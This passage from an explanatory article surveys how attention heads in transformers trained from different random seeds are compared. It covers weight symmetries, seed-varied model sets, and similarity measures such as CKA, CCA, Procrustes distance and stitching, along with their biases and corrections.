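# Do the attention heads of independently trained transformers learn different representations, and how is such diversity measured?

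## Attention heads, random seeds and three meanings of "different"

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its output depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that start out random and that training gradually adjusts until the model predicts a large body of text well. Because the starting weights are random, training the same architecture twice on the same text produces two different sets of weights. The two models usually predict about equally well, but it is much less clear whether they do so through the same internal computations.

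The doubt matters most to researchers who explain a model by studying its parts. Much of their work describes what individual attention heads do, often based on a single trained model. Attention heads are small parallel units that move information between tokens. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) imagine two teams that train the same architecture on the same data, and ask whether the two models will contain the same heads. If they don't, an account of what a head does may apply to little beyond the training run that produced it.

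### Inside an attention layer

For each token, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's embedding (a learned vector that stands for the token) and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with feed-forward layers, which work on each token separately. Both read the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and write to it by adding the result of another matrix multiplication.

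An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Their input at token $j$ is the residual stream $x_j$, a row vector of width $d$. Each head has query, key and value matrices ($W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$), which project $x_j$ to a smaller width $d_h$, and an output matrix $W_O$, which maps the head's result back to width $d$. In GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model that many of these studies use, $d$ is 768 and each layer has 12 heads with $d_h = 64$.

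The head computes a query $x_iW_Q$ and a key $x_jW_K$ for every token. The dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key, divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$, is a score for how strongly token $i$ should draw on token $j$. The softmax function then turns token $i$'s scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The table of these weights for all tokens in a text is the head's attention map. In a model that predicts the next token, token $i$ can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. The head also computes a value $x_jW_V$ for every token and averages the values using token $i$'s weights. It multiplies the average by $W_O$ and adds the result to token $i$'s stream.

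With the whole text stacked into a matrix $X$, one row per token, a layer of $h$ heads computes

$$\mathrm{MHA}(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{h}\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_{Q,i}\,(XW_{K,i})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)XW_{V,i}W_{O,i}.$$

Textbooks usually describe concatenating the heads' results and multiplying the combined vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to the sum above, because the matrix can be split into one block per head. The sum is more useful here because it shows that the heads in a layer work independently and that later layers receive only their total.

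The query and key weights enter the formula only as the product $W_QW_K^{\top}$, which determines which tokens the head attends to, and the value and output weights only as $W_VW_O$, which determines what it writes. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) therefore represents each head with just two matrices, the QK product and the OV product. Either can change without the other, so two heads may attend to the same tokens but copy quite different information from them.

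### What a seed changes

A random seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the latter "batch composition" because their training code shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so a new seed also changes where the text is cut.

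Most comparisons change both the starting weights and the data order at once. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) includes a test that varies only the starting weights, using models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Benchmark accuracy still differed widely from seed to seed, so different starting weights are enough to make trained models behave differently, at least at that scale and on those benchmarks. A few measures, such as how well the models predicted Wikipedia text, stayed fairly steady.

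Training many copies of a model is expensive, and research on seeds relies on a few public sets of trained models. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) released 25 versions of BERT-Base, an older 12-layer model from Google that fills in masked words using the text before and after them. Each version took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's TPU chips. The team wanted to separate claims about an artifact, meaning one trained model, from claims about the procedure that produced it. They also published 28 snapshots taken during training for each of five runs.

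In the same year, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2021) trained five GPT-2 Small models (124 million parameters) and five GPT-2 Medium models (355 million), each with its own seed and 610 snapshots. The project, Mistral, is unrelated to the French company of that name. The developers had to work around numerical overflow in the attention scores before the runs would finish reliably, and they warned that some finished runs might still have structural flaws. A difference between the heads of two models could therefore come from a flaw in one run rather than from the change of seed.

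PolyPythias is larger. It adds 45 runs to five from Pythia, a family of open language models. This gives ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with 154 snapshots per run. Van der Wal and colleagues flag two of the 410-million runs as outliers. Their survey of earlier sets mentions ten runs of the much larger Llama-2-7B architecture, but the snapshots from those runs are not public. More families have since become available. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses DataDecide and Delphi alongside Pythia as sets of models that differ only in seed. Even so, much of the evidence about heads comes from models that are small by current standards.

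### Changes to the weights that leave every output alone

Many different settings of a model's weights compute exactly the same function, so comparing two models by subtracting their weights fails. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines a function-preserving symmetry as a transformation $g$ of the weights $\theta$ with $f(g\cdot\theta,x)=f(\theta,x)$ for every input $x$. A transformer has several kinds of these symmetries, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) writes out the full family.

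The simplest is reordering the heads. A layer sums the outputs of its heads, so their order does not affect the result as long as each head keeps its own four matrices. Twelve heads have about 479 million orderings, and each layer can be reordered independently. The hidden units of a feed-forward layer can be reordered in the same way.

Another freedom sits inside each head. Take any invertible $d_h\times d_h$ matrix $M$, replace $W_Q$ by $W_QM$, and replace $W_K$ by $W_KM^{-\top}$, where $M^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse. The scores become

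$$(XW_QM)(XW_KM^{-\top})^{\top}=XW_Q\,MM^{-1}\,W_K^{\top}X^{\top}=XW_QW_K^{\top}X^{\top},$$

which are the old scores. Every query and key vector has changed, but the attention map has not. Values and outputs allow the same trick with a matrix $N$ of their own: replace $W_V$ by $W_VN$ and $W_O$ by $N^{-1}W_O$, and the two cancel in $W_VNN^{-1}W_O$. Many models also add constant vectors, or biases, to their queries, keys and values. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, show for the case where $M$ and $N$ are rotations that the cancellation still works if the biases rotate too.

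The last freedom involves the whole network. Before a layer reads the residual stream, a normalisation step rescales it. The simplest version, RMSNorm, divides each token's vector by its length (up to a constant). Multiplying a vector by an orthogonal matrix $G$, meaning a rotation or reflection, doesn't change its length, so $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(xG)=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)\,G$. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) use this to prove that the entire stream can be rotated without changing the network's output. They multiply the embedding matrix by $G$, so that the stream starts out rotated. They then multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by $G^{\top}$ on the left, which undoes the rotation, and every matrix that writes to the stream by $G$ on the right, so that new contributions are rotated too. The final prediction matrix also undoes the rotation.

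Many models use LayerNorm instead, which also subtracts each vector's mean and has learned scales and offsets. Ashkboos and colleagues show how to fold these extra operations into the neighbouring matrices, leaving an RMSNorm network with the same outputs. The rotation applies to that network.

How a model encodes word order affects one of these freedoms. BERT and GPT-2 add a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer, which leaves the analysis above intact. Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. The score between tokens $m$ and $n$ is then $x_mW_QR_{m-n}W_K^{\top}x_n^{\top}$, where $R_{m-n}$ depends on the distance between them and consists of separate 2×2 rotations, each turning at its own speed. Inserting $M$ gives $W_QMR_{m-n}M^{-1}W_K^{\top}$, where $M$ and its inverse cancel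 only if $M$ commutes with $R_{m-n}$ at every distance.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that the matrices that pass are those that rotate and rescale each two-dimensional plane separately. For a head of width 64, this cuts the free parameters in $M$ from 4,096 to 64. Values and outputs keep their full freedom because no position-dependent rotation comes between them. *GaugeQuant* (2026) adds that when several query heads share one set of keys and values, those heads must also share one rotation of the values.

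A single attention layer has essentially no other symmetries. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier theorem for plain attention to rotary encoding. The earlier theorem covers layers whose matrices all have full rank and in which no two heads share a QK product, conditions that almost every setting of the weights meets. If two such layers compute the same function, they have the same number of heads and differ only by a reordering of the heads and by matrices like $M$ and $N$. The condition on shared QK products is needed because one can split a head into two with the same attention map, one writing a fraction $\alpha$ of the original output and the other the rest, as *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) notes.

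The theorem applies only to layers that compute exactly the same function, and layers from two independently trained models never quite do. It identifies which weight differences leave the function unchanged, but it doesn't show whether the differences between models trained from different seeds are of that kind.

### A small example

Take a layer with two heads, a residual stream of width 2, and queries and keys of width 2. Give the first head

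$$W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_K=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For a token with stream $(1,2)$ the query is $(2,2)$. For another with stream $(1,1)$ the key is $(1,2)$, and the score before scaling is $2\cdot1+2\cdot2=6$. Now rotate the head's queries and keys by a quarter turn. For a rotation, $M^{-\top}$ equals $M$, so both matrices get the same factor:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_QM=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_KM=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

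The query is now $(-2,2)$, the key is $(-2,1)$, and the score is $4+2=6$ again. The rotation leaves the score unchanged for every pair of tokens. Finally, we swap the two heads, so the rotated one comes second and keeps its value and output matrices.

A slot-by-slot comparison of the two layers shows nothing in common. Even after correcting for the swap, comparing the first head with its own rotated copy gives a cosine similarity of exactly zero for both the query weights and the key weights. (Cosine similarity is 1 for matrices pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Yet the two layers produce identical output on every text. The quarter turn would also leave the output unchanged in a model with rotary encoding, because rotations of the same plane commute. Replacing $M$ with a shearing matrix would preserve the output in GPT-2 but not in a rotary model.

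This is why "head 3 of layer 5" does not identify matching heads in different models. The head number is only a storage index. The layer number means somewhat more, since layers run in sequence and none of these symmetries moves a head from one layer to another, but two training runs need not place the same function at the same depth.

What a comparison can safely use depends on what each symmetry disturbs:

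| Change | Raw weights | QK and OV products | Attention maps | Residual stream | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder a layer's heads | change slots | same set, new order | same set, new order | same | same |
| $M$ in queries and keys | change | same | same | same | same |
| $N$ in values and outputs | change | same | same | same | same |
| Rotate the residual stream by $G$ | change | change | same | rotated | same |

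The QK and OV products in the last row describe a head cleanly within one model. But products from different models use the coordinates of different residual streams, so one has to align the streams before comparing the products.

### Weights, representations, outputs

"Do two seeds learn different things?" can therefore mean three questions, and the answers need not agree.

One meaning of "different" is that the weights differ. They always do, and as the example shows, we can learn very little from the raw distance between them. Only the differences that remain after removing the symmetries as far as possible are interesting.

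Another meaning of "different" is that the representations differ. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a representation as a matrix with one row for each input and one column for each unit of the layer. If two models receive the same inputs, their rows correspond, but column 7 in one model has no particular relation to column 7 in the other. A fair measure must ignore transformations considered unimportant, such as a rotation, and register all others. Researchers must judge which transformations are unimportant, and measures differ in which ones they ignore. Attention maps are easier to compare because their rows and columns are both tokens, which the two models share, so only the heads need to be matched.

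The third question is whether the outputs differ. These can be compared directly, since both models assign probabilities to the same list of tokens or answers. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. A cruder measure is how often two models give different answers. Two models that are each right on 80 per cent of questions may disagree on as many as 40 per cent of them, if they fail on different ones. On the multiple-choice tests that van der Wal and colleagues used, models trained from different seeds agreed only moderately.

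Klabunde and colleagues reason that if two models give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final prediction step accounts for the whole difference. But we can't tell from similar outputs whether the models' representations are also similar.

Later layers receive only the sum of a layer's heads, so two models might build nearly the same residual stream while dividing the work among their heads differently. The theorem on attention layers rules this out, apart from rare exceptions, when the sums agree exactly on every possible input. It does not rule it out when the sums agree only roughly and on ordinary text, which is the most we can expect from two separately trained models.

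## Centred kernel alignment and other measures of representational similarity

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the score researchers most often use to judge whether two models have nearly the same residual stream. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for comparing neural networks, although its linear form is equivalent to the RV coefficient, a statistic from 1976.

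### Comparing inputs, then comparing the comparisons

Give both models the same $n$ inputs and collect one layer's activations from each as matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input. The widths may differ. Subtract each column's mean. The product $XX^{\top}$ is then an $n\times n$ table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of the activations for inputs $i$ and $j$, in other words how alike the first model makes those two inputs. $YY^{\top}$ is the same table for the second model. Both tables have inputs along both sides, so we can lay one on top of the other, multiply matching entries and add up the results:

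$$\sum_{i,j}(XX^{\top})_{ij}(YY^{\top})_{ij}=\mathrm{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top})=\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2.$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $Y^{\top}X$ holds the covariance (up to a constant) of every unit in one model with every unit in the other, so comparing the tables of inputs gives the same number as comparing the units pair by pair. Dividing by the size of each table puts the score between 0 and 1:

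$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}.$$

This is the cosine similarity of the two tables, each treated as one long vector. It equals 1 when one table is a multiple of the other, and 0 when no unit in one model covaries with any unit in the other.

A kernel is a function that compares two inputs. Linear CKA uses the dot product, which can be replaced with another kernel, such as the RBF kernel $\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which counts only close pairs when the bandwidth $\sigma$ is small. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results with the linear and RBF kernels in most of their experiments, and most later work uses the linear version.

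### Which differences CKA ignores

Rotating $X$ by an orthogonal matrix $G$ leaves the table unchanged, because $XG(XG)^{\top}=XX^{\top}$. If all of $X$ is multiplied by one number, that number cancels in the division, and centring removes any constant shift. CKA is therefore unchanged by rotations, reflections, reorderings of the units, uniform scaling and shifts. This suits the residual stream, because rotating the whole stream need not change the model's output.

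Multiplying $X$ by a general invertible matrix $A$, which may stretch some directions more than others, usually changes CKA because $XAA^{\top}X^{\top}$ usually differs from $XX^{\top}$. This is a drawback when comparing heads by their value vectors. A head's output matrix can undo a stretch in its value vectors, so two heads that compute the same thing may score below 1. Comparing what the heads write to the residual stream avoids the problem.

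Kornblith and colleagues give two arguments against measures that ignore every invertible linear map, even though the next layer could undo such a map. First, when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, an invertible matrix can turn any full-rank representation into any other, so the measure gives every pair the same score. For GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has width 768, this would happen with a few hundred inputs. Second, training is sensitive to stretching, which these measures ignore. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, and in their image networks these directions looked similar across seeds.

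These strongest directions are the leading principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of $X$ along its $i$-th component and $u_i$ the unit vector of the inputs' positions along it, with $\mu_j$ and $v_j$ the same for $Y$. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

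CKA weights each overlap between two directions by the product of their variances, so a few high-variance directions can determine the score. Most criticism of CKA stems from this weighting.

### The main alternatives

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a direction in $X$ and a direction in $Y$ along which the inputs' positions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the narrower representation (of width $p$) runs out. The usual summary is the mean correlation,

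$$\bar\rho=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i.$$

CCA is invariant to every invertible linear map, so it gives low-variance and high-variance directions equal weight. SVCCA reduces the influence of low-variance directions by computing $\bar\rho(X_k,Y_l)$, where $X_k$ and $Y_l$ keep only enough principal components to cover a set share of the variance, often 99 per cent. SVCCA is invariant to an invertible linear map only if the map leaves the set of retained directions unchanged. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) averages all the correlations, giving more weight to those that account for more of the representation.

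Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one representation onto the other as well as possible and measures what is left:

$$\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\|Y-XQ\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|Y^{\top}X\|_*.$$

The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, whereas the squared Frobenius norm in CKA is the sum of their squares. Rotations do not change the distance. If both matrices are first scaled to norm 1, uniform scaling does not change it either, and it ranges from 0 to 2.

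Angular CKA, $\theta=\arccos\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)$, has the same invariances as CKA. Unlike $1-\mathrm{CKA}$, it also satisfies the triangle inequality, a property that matters when clustering many seeds. Suppose the tables of three models lie at angles of 0, 30 and 60 degrees in one plane. Under $1-\mathrm{CKA}$, the distances from the first to the second and from the second to the third are each $1-\cos30°=0.13$, but the distance from the first to the third is 0.5, which is more than their sum.

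Nearest-neighbour measures discard distances altogether. If $N_k^X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in the first model, the mutual nearest-neighbour score is

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)|}{k}.$$

A measure that compares sets of nearest neighbours ignores any change that leaves these sets intact, including some severe distortions of the overall layout. A hybrid measure, CKNNA, computes CKA using only pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both models. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula.

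Model stitching tests whether one model can use the other's representation. One runs the first model up to some layer, passes its activations through a small trained map $s$, and lets the remaining layers $h_2$ of the second model finish the job. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, turn this into a score by dividing accuracies:

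$$S(1\to2)=\frac{\mathrm{accuracy}(h_2\circ s)}{\mathrm{accuracy}(h_2)}.$$

Stitching ignores any difference between representations that $s$ can undo, including any invertible linear map if $s$ is linear. Almudévar and Ortega show why stitching in one direction is not enough. A layer's input can always be stitched into its output, because the layer itself can serve as the map, but the reverse fails if the layer has discarded information. They take the lower of the two scores. Even a good score covers only the information that the task requires, and the representations may differ in everything else.

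A CKA of 0.7 has no obvious meaning, unlike the accuracy ratio from model stitching. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) makes this criticism of CKA after comparing the two measures on image networks, and reports that a variant of CKA can differ considerably from the corresponding stitching result.

### One pair of representations, several scores

Suppose two models share one direction, along which the activations have variance 10. Each model also has 20 private directions of variance 1, unrelated to anything in the other model. With plenty of inputs, only the shared direction contributes to the numerator of CKA, which is $10\times10=100$. Each of the two factors in the denominator is $\sqrt{10^2+20\times1^2}=\sqrt{120}$, so CKA is $100/120=0.83$, even though the shared direction is only one of each model's 21 directions and holds a third of its variance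 (10 of 30 units).

The other measures see the same pair quite differently:

| Measure | What it ignores | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | rotation, uniform scaling | 0.83 |
| Angular CKA | rotation, uniform scaling | 34° (0° identical, 90° unrelated) |
| Mean CCA | any invertible linear map | 0.05 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of variance | invertible maps that preserve the retained directions | 0.05 |
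| Procrustes distance, after scaling | rotation, uniform scaling | 1.33 (0 identical, 2 unrelated) |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | anything that preserves the neighbour sets | depends on $n$ and $k$ |
| Stitching with a linear map | any invertible linear map | depends on the task |

CCA gives one correlation of 1 and 20 of 0, so the mean is $1/21$, or about 0.05. SVCCA gives the same score at a threshold of 99 per cent of the variance, because reaching that threshold takes all 21 directions. At 50 per cent it would keep only six, and the score would rise to 0.17. The Procrustes distance is $2-2\times10/30$, which directly reflects the third of the variance that is shared. Stitching would succeed completely on a task that needs only the shared direction and fail on one that needs the private directions.

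CKA is so high because it squares the variances. Raising the shared variance to 30 increases CKA to $900/920=0.98$, even though 20 of the 21 directions in each model are still unrelated. Lowering it to 3 reduces CKA to 0.31. A high CKA between two seeds is good evidence that their strongest directions agree, but most of the directions in which the models could differ hardly affect the score.

### Do the measures notice what matters?

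Kornblith and colleagues proposed a sanity check for similarity measures. If two networks differ only in their random seed, each layer of the first should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in the second. They trained ten small convolutional networks (a standard design for images) on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Linear CKA matched layers correctly 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent for PWCCA and 1.4 per cent for mean CCA.

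They also trained ten translation models and compared the 12 sublayers of their encoders, the part of each model that reads the source sentence. The gap disappeared on these transformers, and every measure did far better than chance. On the residual stream, linear CKA was right in 73.6 per cent of cases, a version of CCA that averages squared correlations in 95.2 per cent, and CKA with a medium-width RBF kernel in 98.1 per cent. The case for preferring linear CKA is therefore weaker for transformers than its popularity suggests.

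Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, wanted a measure to be both specific and sensitive. Specific means that a change of seed alone should not produce a large distance, and sensitive means that the measure should detect when a representation loses information the model needs.

To test specificity, they compared five pairs of BERT-Base models trained with different seeds. PWCCA failed the test because layer 7 of the first model was further from layer 7 of the second than from any other layer of the first. CKA could distinguish layer 7 of the second model from layers 4 and 10 of the first, and Procrustes distance could distinguish layers that were at least four or five apart.

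To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted a layer's principal components, starting with the weakest. They measured the damage with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations to tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted a deletion as detected once the distance from the original representation exceeded the typical distance between models trained from different seeds. On BERT's last layer, CKA didn't reach that threshold until 97 per cent of the components were gone and the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent. Procrustes distance reached it with about 85 per cent of components deleted and accuracy at 70 per cent, and PWCCA with about 55 per cent deleted and accuracy at 75 per cent. CKA therefore behaved in a real model as it did in the worked example, changing little when the layer lost hundreds of weak directions that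 together carried much of the useful information.

The specificity test favours measures that rate seeds as similar, so a measure's passing it is not evidence that seeds learn the same thing. Ding and colleagues knew that their intuitions needed refining, and they also ran tests that assume less. For each large set of representations, they took the most accurate one as a reference and checked whether representations farther from it also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives some of their rank correlations for language models, where 1 means that the two orderings match exactly.

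| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | sentences built to mislead | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

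In the third row, 100 copies of one pretrained BERT differed only in the random seed of a short fine-tuning run. The distances between their representations partly tracked differences in how well they performed on unusual sentences, even though the activations came from ordinary ones. So some of the seed differences that CKA understates affect behaviour. In the last two rows, where the models also had different pretraining seeds, no measure was very useful.

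Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes distance because it never performed much worse than the best measure. They explain its advantage with two representations that have the same directions but different singular values. The CCA distance between them is zero, CKA depends mainly on the largest singular values, and Procrustes distance sums the squared differences between all of them.

### Changing the score without changing the network

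CKA can also report a large difference where little of importance has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analysed what happens when one copies a representation and moves some of the inputs together in one direction. Let $\rho$ be the share of inputs that stay put (the set $S$). As the others move ever further away, the CKA between the copy and the original approaches

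$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of }S\|^2}{\text{mean of }\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{D},\qquad D=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

$D$ is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many directions the representation uses. In the worked example, $D = 30^2/120 = 7.5$, out of 21 directions. The limit is usually small and does not depend on the direction in which the inputs moved. The next layer may not use that direction, in which case the network's output stays the same even though CKA falls sharply.

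Moving one input far enough from the rest has the same effect. Even among thousands of inputs, one outlier can bring the CKA of two otherwise identical representations close to zero. Outliers can also raise the score. Davari and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a few dominant images caused the high CKA between the late layers of very large image networks.

They tested the theory on the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10. A linear classifier assigned about 91 per cent of the layer's activations to the right class. They then moved some of these activations in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered activations dropped almost to zero, although the same classifier still sorted over 90 per cent of each set correctly.

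A further experiment retrained the network to produce chosen CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs close to the original. Accuracy, initially 85.9 per cent, fell by 0.4 percentage points when all the layers were made to look alike and by 0.5 when they were made to look as different as possible. Retraining could even produce charts of layer-by-layer scores in the shape of a Christmas tree and a carrot. A plot of the activations in the network whose layers now looked alike showed that part of a single class had moved away from everything else. This is the same change the theorem describes, although the retraining did not specify it.

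Ordinary comparisons between seeds involve no deliberate manipulation, and Davari and colleagues say that some of these changes may be rare in practice. The sensitivity to outliers is harder to dismiss, because it needs only a few unusual inputs. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures, including ones with a simple interpretation such as Procrustes, and plotting the activations. A nearest-neighbour score also helps here, because moving a well-separated group as a whole leaves most inputs with the same neighbours. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) offers another similarity measure, based on maps between functions defined on the two sets of activations. Under shifts of this kind, this measure fell at first but then stayed near 0.78, while CKA kept falling.

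### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two nearly identical pictures will probably produce similar activations in any network, trained or not. Both comparison tables therefore get some of their pattern from the data, and CKA counts that shared pattern as similarity between the networks. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, using the first layer of ResNet-18, a common image network. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained one. The CKA between these two was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, even though the second pair should have far more in common.

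The remedy is to subtract the part of each table that the inputs can explain. With $K_0$ as the table of similarities between the raw inputs and $K$ as the table for a layer, one computes

$$K'=K-\hat\alpha K_0,$$

choosing $\hat\alpha$ by least squares. A technical step then removes any negative eigenvalues, which a valid kernel table cannot have, and ordinary CKA compares the results. After the correction the random pair scored 0.43 and the related pair 0.72.

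Cui and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish 50 pairs of trained networks from 50 random pairs. Averaged over the blocks of the network, plain CKA identified 24 per cent of the trained pairs and the corrected version 50 per cent. The improvement came entirely from the early blocks. In the later blocks, neither version identified any trained pairs, perhaps because the trained networks had learned to recognise different kinds of objects.

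The correction assumes that the inputs affect the table in a simple additive way, and it needs a sensible $K_0$. For images, $K_0$ can be computed from the pixels. For text, researchers must first decide what makes two inputs similar, and the corrected score will depend on that choice.

### Similarity that comes from chance

CKA gives two unrelated representations a score near zero only when there are many more inputs than directions. The diagonal entries of the two tables compare each input with itself, so they are large and positive whatever the models have learned, which raises the score. For two unrelated sets of random activations with $n$ inputs and participation ratio $D$, the expected score is roughly $D/(n+D)$. If all 768 directions of a layer are equally strong, unrelated representations have a CKA of about 0.43 with 1,000 inputs and about 0.88 with 100. Real activations vary mostly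 along a few directions, so their chance level is lower, but it is not zero.

Murphy and Zylberberg (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, encountered this bias when comparing networks with brain recordings, which have few inputs and many measurements per input. Independent random data could drive the standard CKA score to its maximum. The score expected by chance also depended on the width of the representations, so scores for different widths weren't comparable. Their remedy is debiased CKA, which replaces the sums in the formula with unbiased estimates that leave out the diagonals of the kernel matrices. Only the debiased version showed alignment that came from the images people had been viewing.

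Debiasing in this form works only for CKA. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, developed a correction that applies to any measure. Shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that each input in one model meets a random input in the other, and compute the score again. After, say, 200 shuffles, take the value $\tau$ that only 5 per cent of the scores exceed, and rescale the observed score $s$:

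$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right).$$

After calibration, a perfect match still scores 1, and anything within the range of chance scores 0. On random data with up to 2,048 dimensions, the calibrated scores stayed at zero, while the raw scores rose with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. For CKA, the results closely matched those of an existing debiasing formula. Procrustes distance, which Ding and colleagues favoured, has the same flaw as CKA and needs the same correction. Mutual nearest neighbours hardly needs it, because its chance level is $k/(n-1)$ regardless of the layer's width, or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,000 inputs.

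Searching for the best match inflates similarity scores in another way. Studies often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. This maximum grows with the number of pairs, even if the models have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeating the entire search after each shuffle, with the same shuffle for all layers, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adopts the procedure. The same inflation occurs when looking for a head's best match among the 144 heads of another GPT-2 Small.

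These corrections can change conclusions. An influential hypothesis holds that larger models of all kinds, including vision and language models, converge on the same representation. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, and found that raw CKA rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Calibration reduced this correlation to 0.45, and the one for Procrustes from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models were therefore more similar to the vision models in which inputs they placed close together, but there was little sign that the overall layout became more similar.

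Two seeds of one architecture have the same width and depth, so the chance level is much the same for every pair, and raw scores can at least rank the pairs fairly. Calibration matters most when comparing seeds of a small model with seeds of a large one. Calibration's guarantee holds only if the rows are interchangeable, and tokens from the same sentence are not. Gröger and colleagues advise shuffling such data in ways that keep the groups intact. Calibration also does not replace Cui and colleagues' correction. Shuffling breaks the link between the two models' inputs, so any similarity that comes from both models having read the same text disappears from the baseline and remains in the calibrated score.

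## How to compare one attention head with another

Comparing individual heads, unlike comparing whole layers, requires choosing which property of a head to measure and which head in the other model to compare it with.

### Three things to compare

A head's attention map shows which tokens it attends to in a given text. Its output is the set of vectors it adds to the residual stream, one per token. Its QK and OV products determine what it would do on any text.

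| Object | Unaffected by | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attention map | $M$, $N$ and rotation of the stream | what the head writes |
| Head output | $M$ and $N$ | which tokens the information came from |
| QK and OV products | $M$ and $N$ | which inputs occur in practice |

Here $M$ and $N$ are the matrices that cancel inside a head. Because heads can be reordered, every comparison also needs a rule for pairing them.

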